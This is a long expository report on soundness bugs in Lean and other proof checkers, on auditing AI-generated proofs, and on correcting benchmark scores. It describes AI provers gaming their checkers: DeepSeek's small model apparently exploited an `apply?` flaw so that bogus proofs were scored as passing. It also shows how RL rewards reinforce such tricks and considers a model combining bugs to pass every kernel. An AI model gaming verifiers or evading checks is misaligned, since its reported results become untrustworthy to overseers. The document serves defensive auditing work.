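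Here is a hypothetical audit with invented numbers. An archive holds 4,000 finished Lean projects, and a faulty version checked 2,600 of them. The auditor manages to rebuild and export 2,340, and the other 260 no longer build. The repaired kernel accepts 2,294 of the exports and fails on 46:

| Cause of the failure | Projects | How the auditor identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The export format has changed | 21 | The checker stops while reading the file, and a newer exporter solves the problem |
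| The new kernel limits recursion depth or the size of numbers | 14 | The proof passes when the auditor raises the limit |
| The machine has too little memory | 7 | The proof passes on a larger machine |
| A metaprogram built a malformed data type by mistake | 3 | The theorem passes once somebody corrects the type |
| Somebody misused the bug | 1 | The auditor can extract a short proof of `False` |

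Version changes caused 35 of the 46 failures, and only four projects relied on the bug. Announcing that "46 proofs fail after the fix" would overstate the bug's effect more than tenfold.

J. L. Nielsen, a critic of the Riemann proof, mentioned that Comparator had rejected it under a different version of Lean. Schiller lists incompatible versions, exporter problems, resource limits, unsupported declarations and a genuine failure as possible causes, and notes that nobody had established which one was responsible. A rejection like this should count as "not checked" until its cause is known.

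### Tracing what depends on a bad proof

Suppose a single lemma in the hypothetical archive relies on the bug. Every theorem that cites the lemma, directly or through other theorems, then lacks a valid proof. To find them all, the auditor needs a record of which declarations mention which others.

Schiller built such a map for the Riemann proof, working in the opposite direction. A program started from the final theorem and collected everything its statement and proof mention, then everything those mention, and so on. It collected 1,478,219 declarations, including 1,246,092 theorems. An audit would build the same links for the whole archive and follow them backwards from the bad lemma to the results that depend on it.

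The program read the compiled proofs because tactics can insert lemmas that never appear in the source text. Schiller wrote two versions of the search and confirmed that they produced identical lists. The first run skipped some declarations to reduce clutter, which could have hidden a use, so the second run skipped nothing. These precautions are worth copying because a search that misses one dependency may clear a theorem that has no valid proof.

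In the hypothetical archive, six theorems cite the bad lemma directly. Including indirect uses, 212 theorems in the same project and 35 in another project that imports it depend on the lemma, 247 altogether. These theorems are now unproved, though they may still be true. The lemma is false as stated, but 180 of the 247 need only a weaker, provable version. Replacing the lemma with that version and rebuilding restores the proofs of those 180 theorems and leaves 67 open.

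The trace must also start from the malformed data type itself, because another theorem may use the type without depending on the lemma. The trace covers only the archive, so it misses papers that cite one of the 247 theorems and private projects that import them. The authors therefore have to publish the list of affected theorems.

### Accident or intent

A rejection by the repaired kernel can establish that a proof relied on the bug, but not why. The source code offers some evidence.

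One sign is a direct call to the kernel. Schiller searched the Riemann archive for 16 words associated with bypassing the normal checks. The search found two calls to `addDecl`, the function that sends a declaration to the kernel, and both copied existing theorems under new names. Legitimate metaprograms routinely make such calls, so a direct call is only a reason to read the surrounding code. The search also cannot find a bypass that uses none of the listed words.

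A declaration that the front end would reject is stronger evidence, because a program must have constructed it; nobody could have typed it into a source file. The program's author may still have made an honest mistake, as with the metaprograms in three of the hypothetical projects.

Definitions with no mathematical purpose are the easiest sign to misread. The Riemann proof relies on a condition called `anyGeometry`, which sounds geometric but is defined as `True`, and Schiller confirmed that the final theorem depends on this definition. Nielsen argued that this made the proof void, but a condition that always holds does no harm, because "if true, then P" means the same as P. The proof that the condition holds is created in one place, and later steps copy it without extracting information from it.

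In an exploit, by contrast, the contradiction has to come from the strange definition, so some later step must use that definition. The auditor should therefore check what the rest of the proof derives from it. Programs can help, but in a test Schiller's missed a use in which a proof was passed directly to another theorem as an assumption.

Even good evidence that a bug was exploited deliberately may not show whether the AI model or its user intended it. Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* on 3 December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean bugs without an explicit request, only "publicity stunts" in which somebody made an agent look sneaky. Max, one of the two people behind the bet discussed below, has written that Kumar found the Collatz bug and used it "cheekily" in the launch of his company. Determining who intended the exploit requires the prompts and session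 logs, and a proof archive rarely contains either.

### The round-trip test

Thomas, the other bettor, suggests a test that relies on Lean's front end rejecting the data type in the false Collatz disproof. A program would load the exported declarations into a fresh Lean process, write each one back as ordinary source text and pass the text to the front end. A person would then examine the declarations that fail.

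The harmless `Chain` type from the Collatz case, which contains a `Box Chain 7`, would pass. If a metaprogram had stored a truth value where the number belongs, the round trip would produce this text:

```
inductive Chain where
  | stop : Chain
  | next : Box Chain true → Chain    -- error: expected a number
```

The front end stops at `true`, in a position the kernel did not examine before version 4.32.2. Thomas also found that Lean's editor returned an error when he tried to inspect the malformed type from Kumar's proof.

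The main advantage of this test is that it doesn't require knowing about the bug beforehand. A round trip could have flagged Kumar's data type on the day he published it, whereas a recheck with a repaired kernel is possible only after the repair.

But the test cannot detect misuse of a bug that can be written in ordinary source text. For example, a proof exploiting CVE-2026-72705, which plain definitions could trigger in Rocq, would pass an equivalent test there. False alarms are also likely, because printed source can omit details that Lean cannot reconstruct, and legitimate metaprograms generate declarations that nobody would write by hand. Running the test on Mathlib first would show which kinds of legitimate declaration fail. Nobody appears to have published such a run, so the test is better suited to choosing which proofs to read than to rejecting proofs.

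### Proofs that cannot be rebuilt

The 260 hypothetical projects that no longer build are the hardest part of the audit. If misuse were as common in them as in the rest, the expected number of cases would be 260 × 1/2,340, or about 0.1. That estimate may be too low because it assumes that projects break at random, and someone hiding an exploit has a reason to let a project break.

What an auditor can still conclude depends on what survives:

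| What survives | What the auditor can do | Strongest possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Export file | Run current kernels on it | Whether the exported proof is valid |
| Source, pins and libraries | Rebuild with the old version, then export | Whether the rebuilt proof is valid |
| Compiled files only | Load them with exactly the same Lean version, then export | Whether that proof is valid, but not that it came from the published source |
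| Source that no longer builds | Search the text, or port the proof to a newer version | "No sign of misuse", or a new proof of the theorem |
| Logs and axiom audit only | Read them | That the checker reported success at the time |
| Nothing public | Ask the owner to recheck | Whatever the owner reports |

Comparing compiled files with official copies can help detect tampering. Sutherland confirmed that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official download byte for byte. The same match in an old project would rule out tampering with its copy of Mathlib, provided the official download still exists.

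If somebody can regenerate only a sample of the lost files, as Tomar did with 24 packages of the second matrix proof, the size of the sample limits what a clean result can show. A single faulty package is enough to invalidate the theorem, but even if 12% of the packages were faulty, a random sample of 24 would miss all of them about one time in twenty (0.88^24 ≈ 0.05).

The owner of a private proof, such as a company that has verified its own software, can run the recheck and publish the log with a checksum of the export file. Outsiders must still trust the owner's result, but a certifier who later receives the file can use the checksum to confirm that it is the file the owner checked.

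### What is known about past misuse

The best-documented case of a library relying on checker bugs comes from Mizar, an older proof assistant with a large mathematical library. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023) describes a rewrite of Mizar's checker that uncovered four ways to prove a contradiction.

One of the four involved statements with dots in the middle, such as "1+1 ≠ 3 and … and 2+2 ≠ 3". This can mean that no number from 2 to 4 equals 3, which is false, or that neither 1+1 nor 2+2 equals 3, which is true. Mizar compared only the two ends of such statements, so it treated the two readings as the same. Correcting this broke library proofs that had passed only because of the loose comparison, and the library's maintainers had to repair them. Nothing suggests that the theorems were false.

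A different fault affected 46 articles, though there is no known way to derive a contradiction from it. Mizar is supposed to use certain facts about empty sets only if an article requests them, but two missing checks cancelled each other out, and the checker used one of these facts without the request. Authors routinely delete import lines as long as the article still passes, so the fault let them delete a line they needed. Restoring it fixed all 46 articles. This pattern suggests that the articles relied on the fault by accident, because many authors shared the same habit and the repair was trivial.

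The clearest known case of a Rocq proof that depended on a checker bug is a MetaRocq proof that relied on a hole in the guard checker, apparently by accident. Rocq's list of critical bugs has no field for proofs that depended on a bug. Even the entry for the bug that Tassi found by rechecking Mathematical Components does not record whether any theorem in that library depended on it. The list therefore cannot show that no Rocq library ever depended on one of these bugs.

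Lean's developers and users have mostly offered impressions. In December 2025 Rute wrote that AI systems exploiting Lean's quirks had "been rare so far", and Breitner made a similar remark a year later. Both follow the subject closely, but neither was reporting the result of a search. No organisation appears to have published the result of the recheck that Brossard recommended for security-critical proofs.

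| Collection | Has anyone searched it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current Mathlib | Yes, with repaired kernels | None found |
| Riemann hypothesis proof | Yes, with several kernels | None found |
| Old Mathlib versions and most other Lean projects | No published search | Unknown |
| OpenAI's October 2026 papers with Lean code | Not systematically by 12 November, according to Xena | Unknown |
| Rocq libraries | Only in part | At least one accidental use |
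| Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs | Indirectly, because the editors rerun it with each release | No published count |
| Mizar's library | Yes, with a rewritten checker | Accidental uses, since repaired except where the fault itself remains |

A lack of reports from earlier years is also weak evidence that no proof used a bug. The old external checkers stopped working when Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, as Carneiro notes, so early Lean 4 proofs had no independent check. Bolan and colleagues believe that their algebra project was the first to use lean4lean for such a check. Projects that recheck their own proofs can still have gaps. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) describes a monthly kernel replay that could not finish on the library's third version because every file imported all of Mathlib. The replay has worked since the developers narrowed the imports.

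A misuse could therefore go unnoticed, most easily in a theorem that nobody has a reason to doubt. Famous claims get quick attention. When Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, asked Lean's forum about a 140-line file, somebody spotted within six minutes that its statement wrongly included zero. Kumar's far better disproof lasted only three days. A routine lemma in a working library would attract no such scrutiny, so a misuse there would stay hidden until somebody rechecked the lemma with a repaired checker.

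### The bet between Max and Thomas

Max and Thomas announced their $256 bet in September 2026. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof passes Comparator and takes at least 48 hours to expose, even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on Lean's forum. The flaw can be either a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean.

The loser pays the winner's chosen charity. Both agree that a win for Max would be a sign that the model is seriously misaligned and that Lean urgently needs hardening.

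Max has about eight years' experience with formal methods but does not consider himself a Lean expert. He argues that money will lead AI companies to train models on theorem proving, because a computer can grade it, and that models trained this way keep learning to cheat. He expects cheating to get past human reviewers because models are improving quickly and code can be very hard to read. Because of his background in security, he also doubts that anyone can list every line of attack in advance. He mentions Rowhammer, an attack that changes a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of the chip.

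Thomas also expects some AI system to exploit Lean, but he is counting on the subsequent investigation to uncover the exploit. Besides the conspicuous function calls that exploits need and the safety of export files, he relies on exploits being brittle. Lean lets programmers inspect a proof in many ways, including the round trip, and a trick that gets past the kernel is unlikely to look normal in all of them. He also argues that Lean has a limited number of places to hide something, however capable the model, and that the community collectively understands nearly all of them.

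Thomas has the better case on exotic attacks, because an exploit that corrupts memory on one machine would have to work again in every checker that reads the export file. Max's case is stronger on very large proofs. Schiller could not find the central mathematical argument among the Riemann proof's 1.48 million declarations. Reviewers of a proof like that depend on automatic tests, which a model can run before it submits. Errors in the trusted statement also support Max's case, and Thomas concedes that he gave them little thought.

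The bet was still open in early December 2026. Kumar's disproof does not count because it came before the announcement. The nearest candidate since then is the Riemann proof, which was AI-generated, passed Comparator and drew intense discussion, but it is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified both the statement and the proof a day after the release. Nielsen's objection does not change this, since a pointless definition does not invalidate the theorem.

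The deadline is in September 2027. A win for Thomas would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because Max can win only if somebody exposes a flawed proof by then. Thomas would win even if an exploit existed but stayed hidden past the deadline.

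## Correcting AI theorem-prover results after a flaw in checking

AI developers compare theorem provers by how many problems from a fixed set each proves, so a fault in the checking can put a wrong score into a published paper. In the best-documented case, from spring 2025, Lean's kernel worked correctly and the fault was in the software around it.

### How a prover gets its score

A benchmark is a collection of formal theorem statements without proofs. miniF2F, for example, has 488 problems, many from school competitions, split equally into validation and test sets. PutnamBench has more than 600 problems from the Putnam, a North American mathematics competition for undergraduates. An AI model writes a proof, Lean compiles it, and a script reads Lean's output and records a pass or a fail. Models usually get many attempts at each problem. "Pass@1024" means that a problem counts as solved if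 any of 1,024 attempts passes.

The more attempts an AI prover makes, the more likely it is that at least one invalid proof will pass because of a flaw in the checker. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploiting the flaw, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts does so is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%.

A flaw can enter at three points. The kernel may accept an invalid proof, as it did with the false Collatz disproof. The script may misread Lean's output, for instance by treating the absence of an error message as a proof. Or nobody may check that the submitted theorem matches the one in the benchmark. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on Lean's forum, David Xu showed that a file could redefine square root notation so that it does nothing. Lean then accepts a one-word proof of √2 = 2, because the kernel checks only that 2 = 2.

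### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in spring 2025

At the end of April 2025, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, presented two provers from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The large model solved 88.9% of miniF2F's test problems and 49 of 658 on PutnamBench, where the best earlier system in the paper's comparison had solved 8 of 644. The small model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one missed. Ren and colleagues described this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, because the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into a natural number.

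On 1 May, Wang Jingting pointed out on the forum that both of the small model's example proofs in the paper used `apply?`. This tactic searches the library for lemmas that might help and prints suggestions for someone still writing the proof. If no lemma completes the proof, it fills the gap with `sorry`. The other steps in the two proofs established nothing of substance.

Lean normally warns about a `sorry`, but in these proofs Lean 4.9.0 printed neither a warning nor an error. `apply?` had inserted its placeholder without logging an error, and such a placeholder makes Lean suppress later messages about the same proof. `Cardinal.toNat` then left a type level undetermined. This error stopped Lean before it sent the theorem to the kernel, but Lean suppressed the message, so the build succeeded even though Lean had not added the theorem.

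Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that the checking script for that prover relied on Lean's messages and that the new prover's script probably did too. A script that relied on those messages would have recorded these proofs as passing. Rute at first called the fault a soundness bug, but Patrick Massot objected that the term refers to faults in the kernel, which had never accepted the proofs.

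Participants wrongly suspected the program that feeds code to Lean, then a limit on the number of messages, before Thomas Zhu reproduced the fault in plain Lean 4.9.0. While investigating, he also found an unrelated bug in a release candidate of Lean 4.19.0, where the axiom audit reported no axioms for a theorem that contained `sorry`, although the build printed an error. In 4.9.0, the build printed no error, but the audit reported that the theorem was unknown. Running both the build and the audit would have exposed both faults.

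In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) recommended several checks to DeepSeek's team, including a build, an axiom audit and a recheck with lean4checker. He noted that lean4checker alone would have missed this fault because Lean had never stored the theorem. In tests on the forum, the silent failure appeared only in Lean 4.12.0 and earlier, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) dates the repair to 4.20.0. DeepSeek's version was affected on either account.

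The corrections were smaller than the first reactions suggested:

| Result | Reported in April 2025 | After checking | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test half, large model | 217 of 244 | 217 of 244 | None needed |
| miniF2F validation half | 222 of 244 | 221 of 244 | One proof used the flaw |
| PutnamBench, large model | 49 of 658 | 47 of 657 | Two statements were faulty |
| PutnamBench, small model | 23 of 658 | Lower, but the forum thread gives no figure | Several proofs used the flaw |

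The large model's PutnamBench count fell from 49 to 47 because the formal statements of two problems were much easier than they should have been, not because of the Lean flaw. George Tsoukalas, who runs the benchmark's leaderboard, reported on 3 June that all 49 proofs had passed SafeVerify, a stricter checking tool. He found the two faulty statements by comparing the problems with their English originals, and sent DeepSeek corrected versions.

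DeepSeek revised its paper that summer. According to the forum thread, DeepSeek acknowledged in the new version that the small model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems, but said this behaviour was "noticeably absent" from the large model's output. The developer of SafeVerify, who posts as GasStationManager, doubted the claim about the large model because he thought it had written the bad miniF2F proof. A small model may have been responsible for that proof too, since the original paper shows that the proof came from an earlier training stage, in which a 7-billion-parameter prover worked on the subproblems.

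In hindsight, the published scores showed a sign of the flaw. Both models had a fast mode and a slower mode that wrote out its reasoning first. At the largest number of attempts, the small model did better in the slower mode on miniF2F, on DeepSeek's own ProverBench, and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems. On PutnamBench, however, it solved 23 problems in the fast mode and only 11 in the slower one. The large model solved 16 in the fast mode, so it was ahead in that mode if at least eight of the small model's 23 proofs were invalid.

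Later systems have surpassed these scores. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reported a score of 86, compared with the corrected figure of 47. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reported that by October 2026 a general-purpose model in a simple loop could solve 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems.

### SafeVerify and Comparator

SafeVerify compares two compiled files, one containing the benchmark's statement with `sorry` as its proof and the other containing the submission. It replays both files through Lean's kernel, then rejects the submission if it has no theorem with the required name, if that theorem's type differs from the required one, or if that theorem depends on an axiom other than Lean's standard three.

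GasStationManager adapted SafeVerify to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it overnight on DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions. SafeVerify rejected the `apply?` proof, reporting that the theorem was "not found in submission". One other proof failed to compile but passed on a machine with more memory. On Xu's square-root trick, SafeVerify reported that the submitted theorem was about `id 2`, where `id` is a function that returns its input unchanged.

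For the overnight run, GasStationManager made the trusted statements by taking DeepSeek's own files and replacing the proofs with `sorry`, because miniF2F exists in several versions. He acknowledged that this is not the safest practice in general, since a submitted file could contain a trick like Xu's. The trusted statements should instead come from the benchmark's maintainers.

SafeVerify also needs somebody to compile the submission first. Xu pointed out that code in the submission could in principle tamper with the test program so that it always reports success. Comparator, the Lean developers' later tool, separates the steps more strictly:

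1. The organiser supplies a trusted file with the theorem's statement, the name of the theorem and a list of permitted axioms.
2. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, which restricts what its code can do to the rest of the machine.
3. It writes the compiled declarations to an export file.
4. It finds the required theorem in the export and compares its type with the trusted one, including the definitions that the statement uses.
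5. It collects the axioms behind the proof and rejects any that the organiser has not permitted.
6. It sends the exported proof to the kernel, and also to nanoda if the organiser has enabled it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend strict verification but list the `apply?` bug among the problems that Comparator does not address. This seems to be a mistake. The bug left no theorem in the compiled file, so Comparator would not find the theorem at step 4, just as SafeVerify did not find it in the real case. A kernel bug that survives export, however, can let a bad proof pass step 6.

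In January 2026 someone reported a way to bypass SafeVerify, so a benchmark result should state which version of the checking tool was used. SafeVerify and Comparator both remain in use. Moalla and colleagues used SafeVerify as the final check on their proofs, and Lean's public leaderboard uses Comparator to verify submitted solutions automatically.

### Faulty statements

Neither tool can check whether the trusted statement matches the meaning of the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for mismatches in five Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, ProverBench, FormalMath and CombiBench. They counted published variants separately, which gave 13 collections with 10,318 problems in total.

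Some programs search each statement for patterns that often cause mistakes. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and dividing a real number by 0 also gives 0. When a program finds a subtraction or a division, it tries to prove that the problem's assumptions rule out these cases, and it flags the operation only if that attempt fails. Other programs look for contradictory assumptions, added axioms, or particular numbers that make the theorem false.

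The search produced 4,833 findings, most of which are warnings, not confirmed errors. On ProverBench, a language model reviewed the surrounding code and dismissed about a third of the warnings. But for 398 findings, the programs produced evidence that a computer can check, such as a counterexample.

Even the figure of 398 findings needs careful interpretation. More than half of them, 208, are in ProverBench. That benchmark has 199 findings in all about added axioms, and the other benchmarks have none. Two of the miniF2F variants contain the same statements under different splits, so any finding in them is counted twice. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the totals are not error rates.

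Pattern searches cannot find some errors, such as a missing assumption that only the English text mentions. The team tested whether language models could find such errors in 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. A maintainer could use it to decide which problems to read first, but not to correct a benchmark automatically.

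Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. The team took 20 problems that were provably defective and impossible to prove as written. DeepSeek's small model and Kimina-Prover-8B solved none of them. After the team corrected the statements, DeepSeek's model solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the originals, and repairing them lowered the scores of the provers the team tested.

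Faulty evaluation is a separate problem, which the counts mostly don't measure. The study documents ways a scoring script can accept a worthless proof, including the `apply?` bug and compiled evaluation, but not how often this has happened. The 199 axiom findings fall partly under both problems, because the benchmark's file contains the axiom, but the score is wrong only if the script lets a prover cite it.

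Faulty statements matter more as provers improve. Joseph Myers argued in May 2025 that a few bad statements hardly affect a score of 49 out of 657, but would matter once systems solved 80% or 90% of a benchmark. Systems have now passed that point on PutnamBench, where Moalla and colleagues describe a score of 670 out of 672 as solving every solvable problem, so a better prover could not raise it.

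Strong provers also help with repairs. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, the company's system proposed corrections to 15 PutnamBench statements while trying to prove them, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of them. Moalla and colleagues found errors in a collection of research conjectures because their system disproved some statements suspiciously fast. One of these statements was a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, with an assumption missing.

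### Re-auditing a leaderboard

Published scores are hard to compare even when every proof is valid. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI theorem proving, lists miniF2F results with very different budgets. One system made 64 attempts per problem, while another used 32 search runs with 6,400 generated outputs each. The survey takes the scores from each system's own publication instead of running the systems again. After a flaw comes to light, a benchmark's maintainers could do the following:

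1. Collect every proof that passed, not just one per problem, along with the versions of Lean, the library and the checking script. If one proof turns out to be bogus, another attempt may contain a real one.
2. Fix one corrected set of statements for all systems.
3. Recheck the old proofs in the Lean version they were written for, using a strict tool, then export them and run a current kernel on the export. This gives a corrected version of the old score.
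4. Run every available system again on one repaired version of Lean, with the same statements and the same number of attempts. This gives a score that allows a fair comparison.
5. Publish the old and new scores together, with the reason for each change.
6. Mark proofs that nobody can obtain as unconfirmed, and show the score as a range.

The third step should not start by upgrading to the newest Lean. A participant in the DeepSeek thread checked the roughly 440 published miniF2F proofs with Lean 4.19.0, and 73 failed, mostly because lemmas they used had been renamed in the library. Counting those as bad proofs would have lowered the score by about 17%, even though only one proof had used the flaw. *ProofGate*, a pipeline for auditing provers, avoids this problem by checking 635 released proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover against the library version each prover used.

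The fourth step has a similar difficulty, because an older model may have learned lemma names that no longer exist. That is a good reason to publish the corrected old score alongside the new one.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Three systems have attempted a benchmark of 500 problems, and the maintainers discover that their script accepted some proofs that Lean never checked. They also correct several statements. To keep the arithmetic simple, they rerun each system only on problems that lost a valid solution:

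| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 310 | 301 | 295 |
| Proofs the strict check rejects | −22 | 0 | −1 |
| Proofs of faulty statements | −5 | −6 | −3 |
| Solved in the rerun | +4 | +3 | +2 |
| Proofs nobody can obtain | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| New score | 287 | 298 | 263 to 293 |

B replaces A in first place, however many of C's 30 missing proofs are valid. Second place is undecided, because C beats A only if at least 25 of those proofs are valid. C would rank second if the missing proofs were all counted as valid and last if they were all counted as failures.

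The maintainers also need to audit every system, including those nobody suspects. If they had corrected only A's score, to 287, A would have ranked last, behind uncorrected scores of 301 and 295. With the full audit, A may still be second.

### What the model has learned

Correcting a model's score does not change the model. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's large model received a reward of 1 for each proof the checker accepted, even if the proof was bogus, and 0 otherwise. In another stage of training, the developers added accepted proofs to the examples used to train the next version.

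The reward is strongest on hard problems. DeepSeek's method generates 32 proofs of the same theorem and compares each proof's reward with the group's average. Suppose that 31 attempts fail and one passes by using the flaw:

```
Average reward     = 1/32 ≈ 0.031
Standard deviation = √(0.031 × 0.969) ≈ 0.174
Successful attempt = (1 − 0.031) / 0.174 ≈ +5.6
Each failure       = (0 − 0.031) / 0.174 ≈ −0.18
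```

In the standard form of the method, these last two numbers determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt. If all 32 attempts had passed, training would have encouraged none of them. Training therefore strongly encourages a trick that works where honest attempts fail.

The selection of problems may have made this worse. Ren and colleagues trained on difficult problems, but only ones the model could already solve. If they used the same faulty script to decide which problems were solvable, some of the selected problems may have been solvable only by the trick.

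The small model probably learned the trick in this way. It often used `Cardinal.toNat`, one of the trick's two ingredients, in problems where the function had no obvious purpose. Zhu at first thought the combination was a coincidence, but changed his mind after reproducing the fault. Rute reasonably objected that a model that had mastered the trick should have used it everywhere, yet only one of the published miniF2F proofs contained `apply?`. Another participant suggested that training had stopped before the model came to use the trick widely. DeepSeek has not published the training records that could settle this.

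There is little evidence from 2026 on whether this happens generally. Ammanamanchi and colleagues state that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward, but they support this with the DeepSeek case rather than an experiment. Breitner, however, remarked that he had not yet seen an unprompted attempt. Both could be right if provers learn to exploit loopholes mainly when a faulty checker determines their rewards, and if developers now use stricter checkers.

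A developer could test whether a model exploits the flaw by giving it false statements to prove in a sandbox running the faulty version of Lean. Any proof the checker accepted would be an exploit. Running the same test on copies of the model saved during training would show when it started exploiting the flaw. The developer could go back to a copy from before that point, remove the bogus proofs from the training data and resume training with a repaired checker. Moving the existing model to a repaired Lean stops the known exploit from working, but it doesn't remove any tendency to look for others.

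In the discussion of Rute's list, GasStationManager advised every laboratory that trains provers to use the safest possible checking during training as well as for the final score. Strict checks slow training down, but he expected this to be a smaller problem than having to repair a model after most of the computing budget was used.

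## How soon trust is restored, and on what grounds

After a soundness bug, users want to know when they can trust the checker again. Four periods matter, all measured from when somebody reports the bug: the time until the developers have a repair, until users can install it, until somebody has run the existing libraries through the repaired checker, and until people have good reason to believe that few such bugs remain.

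| Clock | The Collatz bug, reported on 28 July 2026 | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | One hour | How fast the developers find the missing check |
| Release | The same day | The release schedule, then each packager |
| Recheck | About half an hour of computing for Mathlib | The size of the library, and whether anybody publishes the result |
| Confidence | Still running | How hard people search, with what tools, and how often the kernel changes |

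The first three can stop within hours or days because each job has a visible end: a merged change, a download, or a log that covers every theorem. Packagers can add weeks for their own users, but they also finish.

Rechecking may get slower as libraries grow. De Moura reported in October that the verified kernel con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, but he warned that the current way of exporting and rechecking whole projects does not scale. One Lean repository already has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura's organisation is working on a binary export format and on incremental checking, which avoids repeating earlier work. Incremental checking would help least after a soundness bug, when everything the faulty kernel accepted needs checking again.

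Restoring confidence has no definite end because it concerns bugs that nobody has found. A year without reported bugs can mean that few are left or that nobody looked hard. New code can also reduce confidence, as it did when the developers extended the kernel for Lean 4. The kernel is changing again as Arthur Adjedj carries out a plan to simplify its logic. Breitner makes the same changes in con-leche and updates its proof so that the simplification does not introduce new soundness bugs.

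### Stérin's search and the summer that followed

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 search several proof checkers for soundness bugs. In about 72 hours of searching, with tips from experts, it found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. People had previously found about one such bug a year in Rocq.

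The old rate of one bug a year therefore reflected how often people came across bugs in Rocq, and was a poor guide to how many it contained. But the experiment does not show that Lean's kernel was safer than Rocq's, because the tips for the two were not equally good. An expert who knows where a checker is weak can save the model most of the search, so the model may find more bugs in the checker with better tips, even if that checker has fewer.

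Lean's clean result from March lasted four months. Between 22 July and 21 August, its developers released repairs for eight faults in the kernel or its runtime that they regarded as threats to soundness. At least two of the eight are in Lean 4.28.0, so they were probably already present in March. Newer models helped to find several of the faults, beginning with GPT-5.6 Sol, which the Lean Language Reference credits with helping Patrick Hulin. An unsuccessful search is evidence about what one model can find with the time and tips it was given, and that evidence becomes less useful when a stronger model appears.

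The overlap between independent searches would be a better measure. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same formula works for bugs:

```
estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both
```

Suppose search A finds eight bugs and search B finds six. If four are the same, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12 bugs, of which the searches have found ten, so about two remain. If only one is the same, the estimated total is 48, and about 35 remain. The estimate will be too low if both searches use similar models, which tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones. Developers could still learn something from the estimate if they recorded every repeat discovery. Lean's release notes credit finders but do not count repeats.

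### The case for many kernels

In a post of 16 March 2026, De Moura argued for checking the same exported proof with several separately written kernels, because a bogus proof would then have to pass all of them. Stérin's results fit this argument. He found bugs in two of Lean's external checkers but none in the official kernel, so a user who also ran that kernel was safe from the bugs he found.

Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was the first serious setback, because it passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda failed to stop exploits of two of the eight faults repaired that summer. It missed Kumar's because of a bug that its developer had just fixed, and it also missed the exploit for #14807. lean4lean had the same gap as the official kernel in Kumar's case, but it probably rejects the exploit for #14807. No bogus proof appears to have passed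 up-to-date versions of all three checkers.

This record supports de Moura's claim that independent kernels still work if users keep them current. The evidence would be stronger if people had tried to get a false proof past all three at once. Most of the known exploits targeted the official kernel, and whether another checker also accepted them was largely chance. A model with access to every checker could search for a combination of bugs that gets a false proof past all of them. Extra kernels also help little if they share mistakes, as the Kernel Arena's results suggest they often do.

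Different kernels can also share a weakness in the software they run on. The `--paranoid` option of `lake check` therefore includes a version of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator. According to de Moura, if something corrupts the memory, this version aborts instead of possibly giving a wrong answer.

### The case for a smaller kernel

Paulson would rather have less to check. He favors the design that Isabelle follows. Robin Milner created the programming language ML for that design. Lean and Rocq build data types into the kernel, whereas Paulson would derive them outside it. He likens building them in to postulating what we want, which Bertrand Russell said in 1919 has "the advantages of theft over honest toil".

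Defining a recursive function in Isabelle starts with a well-founded relation, an ordering with no infinite descending chain. Isabelle then proves, by induction along that ordering, that a function satisfying the user's equations exists. For users who care mainly about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 over his own Isabelle, which he says has had more bugs than either. His "ultimate" choice is Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

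Isabelle's circular definitions are the best counterexample to his argument. Isabelle already derived its data types outside the kernel, but its mechanism for definitions still allowed a contradiction until 2016. A small kernel has fewer places for mistakes, but a single mistake can still allow a contradiction. Stored proofs, unlike Isabelle's proof scripts, also let a stranger check a proof without running its author's code, a use that the comparison to a spare car leaves out.

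Paulson said he was not sure why systems like Lean could not derive recursion from something simpler. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models, announced on 17 August, shows that much of this is possible. It rebuilds any Lean data type from five basic ones: equality, quotients, a one-element type, pairs and the natural numbers. It also generates ordinary Lean theorems stating that the rebuilt type follows the original's rules.

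The difficulty is that Lean has two kinds of equality. Take the rule that a recursive function on the natural numbers returns its starting value at 0:

```
rec z s 0 = z
```

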